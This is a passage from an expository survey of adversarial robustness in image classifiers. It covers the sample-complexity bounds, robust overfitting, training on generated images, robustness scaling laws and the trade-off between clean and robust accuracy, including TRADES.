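Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of data, no training method can avoid needing these extra examples. In their Gaussian model, an example is a list of d numbers. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the list equals yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, where θ is a vector the learner doesn't know. This vector has Euclidean length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, while σ is a constant times the fourth root of d. Each number alone is then almost useless for predicting the label, but all d numbers together identify it.

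A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average w as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 160,000 (a grey picture of 400 by 400 pixels), the entries of θ are ±1, and σ = 10. With a single training example, w is θ plus noise ten times as large as θ's entries. But the signal adds up over all the inputs, while the noise mostly cancels. For new examples of class +1, the score w·x averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

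An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights increases this sum, since absolute values can't cancel. With one training example, the sum is about 1.28 million, so the attack lowers the score by 321,000 and reverses nearly every prediction. Averaging nine training examples cuts the noise in the weights to a third. The attack then lowers the score by only 111,000 and leaves a score of about 49,000, which is 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

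After n examples, the noise in each weight is about σ/√n, so the attack's effect grows with ε·d·σ/√n, while the score stays near d. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows with ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. One example is enough for good clean accuracy, however large d is.

No other learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, close to that of random guessing. The proof draws θ at random. After so few examples, the best estimate of θ usually has no entry larger than ε, so an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. A learner that knows only the training examples then can't tell the two classes apart.

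The result depends on the data. In another model from the same paper, every number in an input is +1 or −1, so rounding to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a layer that did this kind of rounding greatly reduced the number of training digits a robust network needed. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. These experiments agree with the theorem, but photographs don't follow the Gaussian model, so the theorem can't predict how many pictures CIFAR-10 would need.

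### Robust overfitting

Longer training can widen the gap. Ordinary networks can usually train until they have memorised their data without losing test accuracy, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can't. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, then declined while robust accuracy on the training pictures kept rising. They call this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting and also occurs when training uses multi-step PGD.

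| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The choice of when to stop training affects how several newer methods compare with PGD training. TRADES, for example, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's predictions on the original and the perturbed picture. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, measured on a copy of the network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, with the same network design, the same test attack and the best saved copy, reached 57.7%. The stopping point probably explained most of what had looked like a substantial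 advance over PGD training.

Picking the best copy by its test accuracy is a form of cheating, because it uses the test pictures to make a choice, but it made little difference. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 set-aside training pictures to decide when to stop training a smaller network, it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the copy that did best on the test set. They also tried four common remedies for overfitting without early stopping. Two penalise large weights and two alter the training pictures, and they ended with robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%. Wider networks were more robust, but they overfitted too.

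### Unlabelled images

If too few examples are the problem, more pictures should help, but labels are expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that robustness mostly requires predictions to stay the same around natural pictures, and nobody needs a label to check that. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled pictures.
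2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The standard network is accurate on unaltered pictures, so most of its labels are right. Carmon and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model, such labels are enough to make a learner robust even if it starts with only as many labelled examples as ordinary classification needs. The number of unlabelled examples it needs is only a constant factor larger than the number of labelled examples robust learning would otherwise need. Wrong labels shrink the signal in the average, but as long as the right ones clearly outnumber them, the average still points along θ and the noise fades.

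CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, from which the researchers selected 500,000 more pictures. Adversarial training with these extra pictures reached 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest of their attacks, up from 55.4% for TRADES without them. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra pictures improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

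In the SVHN experiment, most of the gain from extra data came from the pictures rather than their labels. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra training pictures, and robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. Rice and colleagues found that adding unlabelled pictures to early stopping was the only remedy they tried that clearly beat early stopping alone. Robust accuracy reached 59.8%, but it fluctuated so much late in training that the average over the last epochs was 52.9%.

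### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Other researchers tried to improve robustness without adding training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) examines how quickly the adversarial loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. The paper reports that the loss surface around the weights was fairly flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then became steeper as overfitting set in. Networks with flatter surfaces also had smaller gaps between training and test robustness.

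The proposed method, AWP, trains for flatness directly. It perturbs a batch of pictures with PGD as usual, then moves the weights in the direction that most raises the batch's loss, changing each layer by no more than a fixed fraction of the size of its weights. It computes the training gradient at the moved weights, undoes the move and applies the gradient to the original weights. Unlike a perturbation to a single picture, a change in the weights affects the loss on the whole batch. One such move per batch was enough to improve robustness.

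Flatness alone doesn't make a network robust. Early stopping gave the flattest surface in the comparison, but it ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only 60%, and other methods did better on the test set. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that large weight perturbations reduce robustness because the network uses capacity to resist them.

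Weight averaging is simpler. The training program keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it a small part of the way (0.5% in many recent recipes) towards the current ones. People then use the averaged copy. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the choice of loss and the use of averaging mattered considerably when networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures. With a million generated pictures added, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

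### Generated images

Since 2021, the largest gains have come from training on images made by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the published results for one large network, WideResNet-70-16. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.11% robust accuracy in 2021 with 100 million generated images. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model and reached 70.69% with half as many images and the same number of epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%.

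It seems odd that training on generated images works, because the classifier already has access to the CIFAR-10 images that the generator was trained on. It wouldn't work in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that first trains a generator on its n examples and then learns from the output. The errors in the generator's estimate of θ would carry over into every example it produced.

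But real classifiers are far from using their data perfectly. The network in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment could fit nearly every perturbed training picture, which suggests that it memorised many of them. A network that sees a new picture every time can't lower its loss by memorising. A generator's built-in tendencies, such as producing smooth variations of what it has seen, may also suit photographs better than the classifier's do. Generated pictures therefore probably help by passing on what the generator has inferred from the 50,000 photographs, in a form the classifier can learn from.

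Experiments without real pictures fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. Its robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.9% with real pictures alone, 73.6% with generated pictures alone, and 73.8% with the best mixture, which was 90% generated. The 56.9% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of generated pictures, because the researchers didn't use early stopping.

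### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the limits of this approach. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and showed each picture only once, with rare exceptions. They used seven generator settings to vary the pictures' quality, which they measured by FID. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, and is zero when the statistics match. It ranged from 1.65 for the best setting to 35.54 for the worst.

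They fitted three kinds of formula to the results. For the simplest, they found the lowest loss that any network reached at each amount of computation, and noted the size of that network and its dataset. As computation increased, the best network size and number of pictures grew at roughly the same rate when the pictures were high-quality. With the worst pictures, it was better to spend most of the extra computation on a larger network.

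Another formula predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N, the number of pictures D and the FID, F:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Lower-quality images raise E. They also lower B, so adding more of them makes less difference. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a linear fit, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. The predictions below use these published constants and give accuracy against 40-step PGD, which is about a percentage point higher than against AutoAttack.

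| Parameters | Generated pictures | FID | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 1.65 | 0.66 | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The second row takes a hundred times as much computation as the first and is about five points higher. The often-quoted ceiling of 90% assumes perfect generated images. With the best generator in the study, the same formula gives a ceiling of 84%.

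In the third formula, poor picture quality can limit the benefit of a larger dataset. Without this limit, the formula wouldn't fit the results from the worst pictures. Its minimum loss with perfect pictures is 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%. All these ceilings lie far outside the range the researchers tested, so it isn't surprising that the formulas differ by a few points.

Within that range, the formulas usefully indicated that the previous best network was too large for the number of pictures it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same total computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters. Another network, trained on 300 million generated pictures and no real ones, reached 71.7%.

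The network with the record score, 73.71%, has 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated pictures and some real ones. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Running that many would take 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

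### Pictures that no longer show their class

The ceiling might come from a flaw in the formulas, or from pictures that nobody could classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test pictures that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions and reported their confidence. The three people then labelled the originals.

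On average, people classified about 64% of the perturbed pictures correctly, and GPT-4 classified about 44% correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling for perfect pictures. The researchers counted a perturbed picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, as when a perturbed horse looked like a dog. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

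This undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter the right answer. The attack can apparently add a faint dog to a picture of a horse that is only 32 by 32 pixels, at least when it follows the gradients of a very robust network. Training may have the same problem, since the researchers show a PGD example from training that looks part horse and part dog but is still labeled "horse".

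The exact figure of 90% is less reliable. All three people belonged to the research group, and their scores imply that they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so the attack can't have caused all their errors. The attack also targeted the network, not people. The human score could match the predicted ceiling partly by coincidence, because the formulas don't account for whether a picture still shows its class.

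### Doubts about the returns to computing power

Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2023. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps, length of training, and whether the training data included a million generated images. The best robust accuracy for a given amount of computation grew only in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%.

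The two studies' results differ less than this suggests. For a hundredfold increase in computation, Debenedetti and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 3 points from 60%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' predicts about 5 from 71%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated pictures, so their larger runs often used the extra computation on repeated pictures or more attack steps. They found that added computation helped more with generated pictures than without them.

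Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that published results can be hard to reproduce. They rebuilt a recipe by Gowal and colleagues and checked the code and settings, but got a robust accuracy of 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. This gap of 3.7 points is larger than many claimed advances. They suspect that such recipes depend on small details of the training setup, but they didn't repeat their own runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

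### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used WideResNets, which apply small filters across the picture. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to combine. Transformers already led the ImageNet leaderboard but had done worse than WideResNets on the small CIFAR datasets. Wu and colleagues suspected that the transformers were overfitting, so they trained them on a mix of real pictures and the 50 million that Zekai Wang and colleagues had generated. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack.

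| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

When trained for equally long, the smaller transformer beats a WideResNet three times its size by 0.6 points, and the larger transformer beats the same WideResNet by 1.5. Training the larger transformer five times as long adds another 2.8 points, so much of the headline result comes from extra computation. The transformers also used a different optimiser, but it made almost no difference when Wu and colleagues tried it on a smaller WideResNet.

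Wu and colleagues' model reached a final 74.97%, 1.26 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' record. It trained for about as long, but had fewer parameters and used fewer distinct images, which were of slightly lower quality. The result isn't on the April 2026 RobustBench leaderboard, so the comparison relies on Wu and colleagues' own test. On CIFAR-100, their transformer reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for the best WideResNet.

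Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formulas only to WideResNets, so transformers could have a higher ceiling or approach it with less computation. But a better design can't recover the right label from a picture that no longer shows its class, so measuring progress near that limit will require a different rule for which perturbations to allow.

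## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually misclassify more unaltered images than standard models do. Papers that introduce a robust model rarely show how many more, because they compare it with earlier robust models. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares 186 robust models on RobustBench with standard models by their accuracy on unaltered images.

### The size of the cost

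The best-controlled comparison is between a robust model and a standard one with the same architecture, because the network's design can't explain the difference in accuracy. Published figures allowed this comparison for 90 of the models. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Same architecture (number of models) | Same or related architecture | Best standard model |
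|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 (41) | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 (9) | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 (10) | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 (30) | 8.5 | 17.9 |

In the exact pairs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the median standard accuracy is 96%. Losing 7.9 points from that level triples the errors, from about 4 to 12 in every 100 images. Losses in individual pairs range from 2.2 to 15.8 points.

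The gaps in the last column are much larger because they also reflect other differences between the models. The best standard models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and they often differ in design from the robust ones. The leaderboards behind this column also include models pretrained on hundreds of millions of extra images. The gap to the best available model may well be useful to someone choosing a model today, but it overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. The choice of reference matters most on ImageNet, where the average gap to the median standard model is only 9.5 points.

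When nobody has published a standard accuracy for a robust model's exact architecture, the "related architecture" column uses a related one as a proxy. For example, WideResNet-70-16, the basis of many leading robust networks, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. One robust ℓ2 model scores 0.17 points higher than this smaller network, but it may not beat a standard model of its own size. On CIFAR-100, the average gap is larger with the proxies, so they don't always make the accuracy loss look smaller. The two columns also cover different sets of models, so the difference between them isn't due to the proxies alone.

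Even the exact pairs differ in more than adversarial training. The ImageNet references come from the networks' original training recipes, and newer recipes give higher standard accuracy. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trained on additional data, which can raise clean accuracy and hide part of the loss caused by adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because both models trained on the same dataset, enlarged with 500,000 extra pictures. Adversarial training gave 6.7 points less clean accuracy than ordinary training.

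How much the lost accuracy matters depends on how often somebody attacks the model. Suppose an operator treats all errors as equally bad and is choosing between RobustBench's standard CIFAR-10 model (94.78% accuracy on clean images, 0% under attack) and the network of Mądry and colleagues (87.14% and 44.04%). The robust network makes fewer errors only if more than about 15% of the images come from attackers. For the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues (93.68% and 73.71%), the threshold is about 1.5%. It rises to about 7% if the alternative is a standard model with 99.5% clean accuracy that fails under every attack. An error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower all these thresholds.

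### The argument that the cost is inherent

Better training might remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, or the trade-off might be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is unavoidable in a simple classification problem.

Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3.

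A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its sign is wrong only if the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations against the label, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label, which changes the mean of the average to −0.3y and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

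Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't get around the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the attacker's limit is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% (δ = 0.04) at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves.

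The factor of 19 comes from inputs that a classifier can't tell apart. Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average about −0.3. When unaltered, these come almost entirely from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. An attacker can produce inputs with the same distribution by altering the 95% of class +1 whose strong feature is right. If the classifier labels these inputs −1, it gains clean accuracy on the 5% but loses 19 times as much robust accuracy on the 95%.

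The researchers also looked for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave some weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

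The theorem depends on the weak features containing information that the strong feature lacks. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they built the problem so that no classifier could be both robust and more than 99% accurate. Photographs seem to be different, since small perturbations rarely confuse people. The researchers reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on such patterns and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes that dependence. The shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this last point by showing that small, fragile patterns help standard networks classify ordinary photographs.

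### Are real classes far enough apart?

Robustness and accuracy inherently conflict only if classes overlap or lie very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close classes are in four image datasets by finding the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit ε | Smallest distance between classes |
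|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

With a few exceptions, pictures from different classes in these datasets are more than 2ε apart, so the permitted regions around them don't overlap. In CIFAR-10, for example, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in at least one colour value. The exceptions are three faulty SVHN examples, which the SVHN figure leaves out, and a few duplicates and noisy pictures in Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes.

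If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still withstand every perturbation up to r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. An unaltered picture of a frog is at distance 0 from the class "frog" and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from "frog" and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, a smallest distance of 0.212 between classes gives r = 0.106, or 27 steps, which is over three times the usual limit.

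Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which don't generalise well enough. If so, better generalisation should raise clean and robust accuracy together. They found large gaps between training and test accuracy for PGD training, TRADES and robust self-training, which uses unlabelled pictures. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise.

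The dropout result is useful evidence, but the measured distances are much weaker evidence than they appear, because a dataset drawn from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With the numbers used above, two examples from different classes have a probability of about 0.56 of differing by less than 1.2, or 2ε, in any one weak feature, and about 10⁻²⁵ of doing so in all 100. In a dataset of a million examples, the classes would therefore almost certainly look completely separated, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples.

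Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every picture that could occur, while they measured only the pictures in the datasets. They therefore don't claim to have proved perfect accuracy and robustness on new data. They argue that very close pairs of pictures from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But the nearest dog picture in a dataset may be much further from a horse picture than the nearest possible dog picture. Bartoldson and colleagues found horse pictures that most people labelled "dog" after an attack changed them by at most eight steps.

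### Are the models too simple?

Robust classification may need a more complicated rule than ordinary classification. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), Nakkiran argues that accuracy falls when the available models are too simple to express such a rule.

A made-up problem with three inputs shows how this can happen. The first two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The third input is always 0.1 times the label. A linear classifier can use the third input to get every unaltered example right, but an attacker who can change inputs by up to 0.2 can flip its sign. This attacker can't flip the signs of the first two inputs, but a linear classifier that uses only those gets at most three of the four combinations right. Making a linear classifier robust therefore lowers its clean accuracy from 100% to 75%.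 A classifier that can multiply the first two inputs gets every example right, with or without the attack.

Nakkiran's own result concerns linear classifiers on one particular problem. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise it as

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0.

If γ were 0.5, for instance, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%.

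If this explanation is right, more flexible networks should lose less clean accuracy, and they often do. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the robust ResNet-50 was 12.4 points less accurate than the standard version, and the gap was 7.6 points for the much larger Swin-L. But limited flexibility can't be the whole explanation. The wide network in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment was flexible enough to fit nearly all its perturbed training pictures, but it still failed on many new ones.

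Morris and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which a classifier can draw any boundary between two classes. They compared the boundary with the lowest robust error to the Bayes boundary, which gives the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs. In any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners, or a constant times ε if it is smooth, where ε is the attacker's limit. The proof also requires one class to become clearly more common than the other on each side of the boundary. Under these conditions, the robust classifier approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks.

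This theorem bounds the distance between boundaries, but a short distance can still mean many errors. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, moving each weak feature by 0.6 changed nearly every prediction of the classifier that used their average. The theorem's constants can also be large. For a smooth boundary, the constant is proportional to the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A version for finite data needs around (1/ε)^(C·d) examples, where d is the number of inputs and C is between 1.5 and 3. With CIFAR-10's inputs and ε = 8/255, even the lower value of C gives more than 10^6,900 examples. The theorem is therefore almost no help in working out how much accuracy is lost at the limits people use.

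The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a statement about linear ones and contrast their own result with earlier work on simple classifiers. A more flexible network can solve the three-input problem above, but it can't recover information that the attacker has destroyed.

### Is there too little data?

Raghunathan and colleagues offer another explanation in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Even if a perfect robust classifier exists and the model can express it, finding it may take more examples than ordinary training needs.

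In one example, an ordinary fit needs only a few labelled points to find a straight line. A robust fit has to give the same answer all around each training point, which turns the line into a staircase. The robust fit needs training points on every step, and where they are missing it can be worse than the straight line. The gap in clean error between the two fits shrinks as the number of training points grows.

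Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training as a remedy. A standard model labels the points missing from the training set, and the robust model is trained to match the standard model's predictions on unlabelled data. For linear regression, they prove that this removes the trade-off, achieving the lowest possible robust error without increasing clean error. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set they tried.

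Training on images from the better generator raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 and also raised its clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Both could not have risen if the conflict between them had been unavoidable at the old level of accuracy. But standard networks can also improve with more data, so the rise in the robust network's clean accuracy doesn't measure how much the gap between robust and standard networks has closed.

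An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues seems to show the opposite. With very few training pictures, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, especially on MNIST. As they added pictures, the advantage disappeared, and the robust networks ended up less accurate than the standard ones. Both findings can be true. In a very small dataset, perturbed pictures may help by adding variety, as other altered copies would. Once a standard network has enough pictures to learn fragile patterns reliably, it can become more accurate than the robust one, which may need much more data to catch up.

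The clean accuracy of adversarially trained models may never catch up completely with that of standard models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many labelled examples per task. The proof covers transformers that learn in context, meaning they receive labelled examples as part of their input and classify a new example without changing their weights. The data follow normal distributions, and the attacker perturbs only the new example.

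The formula for the best robust classifier, which Kumano credits to earlier work, shows why. If the inputs vary independently, the most accurate classifier on unaltered data weights each input by μ/λ, where μ is the input's mean for class +1 and λ is its variance. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy under an ℓ2 limit uses μ/(λ + τ) instead, where τ grows with the limit. The table applies this to the earlier two-input example, with means of 0.1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. An ℓ2 limit of 0.13 corresponds to τ = 0.1.

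| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | (10, 1) | 92% | 69% |
| Highest robust accuracy | (0.91, 0.91) | 86% | 82% |

Both calculations start from exact knowledge of the distributions, so collecting more data couldn't close the 6-point gap in clean accuracy.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart in context, and tested them on classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another image dataset, clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, less than the standard deviation across the five runs.

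The three replies to Tsipras and colleagues are compatible, and the evidence for two of them is fairly good. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and more training images have both reduced the loss of clean accuracy, so a large part of that loss wasn't inherent. Nobody has measured how much would remain with unlimited data. Some loss can remain when the data follow normal distributions, but photographs don't, so the same may not hold for them.

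### TRADES

Whatever causes the trade-off, somebody training a network has to choose a balance. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, makes the choice explicit. It starts from a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the model's prediction. Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust error of 55.96%, made up of 12.86% natural error and 43.10% boundary error. Boundary error is still the larger part in Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, at 19.97% compared with 6.32% natural error.

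Neither error changes smoothly with the parameters, so training can't minimise them directly. TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss that bounds it from above:

loss(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, p(x) is the model's probabilities for all the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The attack inside the second term looks for the perturbation that changes the model's probabilities most, regardless of the correct label. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalizes such changes.

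Suppose two networks classify the same picture of a frog as either "frog" or "toad". Network A gives "frog" a probability of 90%, and network B gives it 70%. The worst perturbation reduces both probabilities to 60%.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the unaltered picture | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence after the perturbation | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| TRADES loss with β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
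| TRADES loss with β = 6 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| PGD training loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Network A, which is more confident on the unaltered picture, has the lower TRADES loss when β = 1, but network B, whose probabilities change less, has the lower loss when β = 6. The two networks have the same loss under PGD training, because that loss depends only on the perturbed picture. With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. If β is extremely high, the easiest way to lower the loss is to give every picture nearly the same probabilities, which makes the network very stable but useless for classification.

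TRADES won a robustness competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping accounted for most of its apparent advantage over PGD training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks with both methods under the same conditions and kept the best saved copy of each. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD had 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.7% and 47.6% for TRADES. TRADES therefore lowered clean accuracy by more than three points and raised robust accuracy by less than one. With WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, however, it raised clean accuracy from 47.8% to 51.1% at the same robust accuracy, so the balance also depends on the dataset and the network.

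### Mixing a standard and a robust model

A mixed classifier combines the probabilities from a standard network and a robust one, instead of training one network to be both accurate and robust. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this without any further training.

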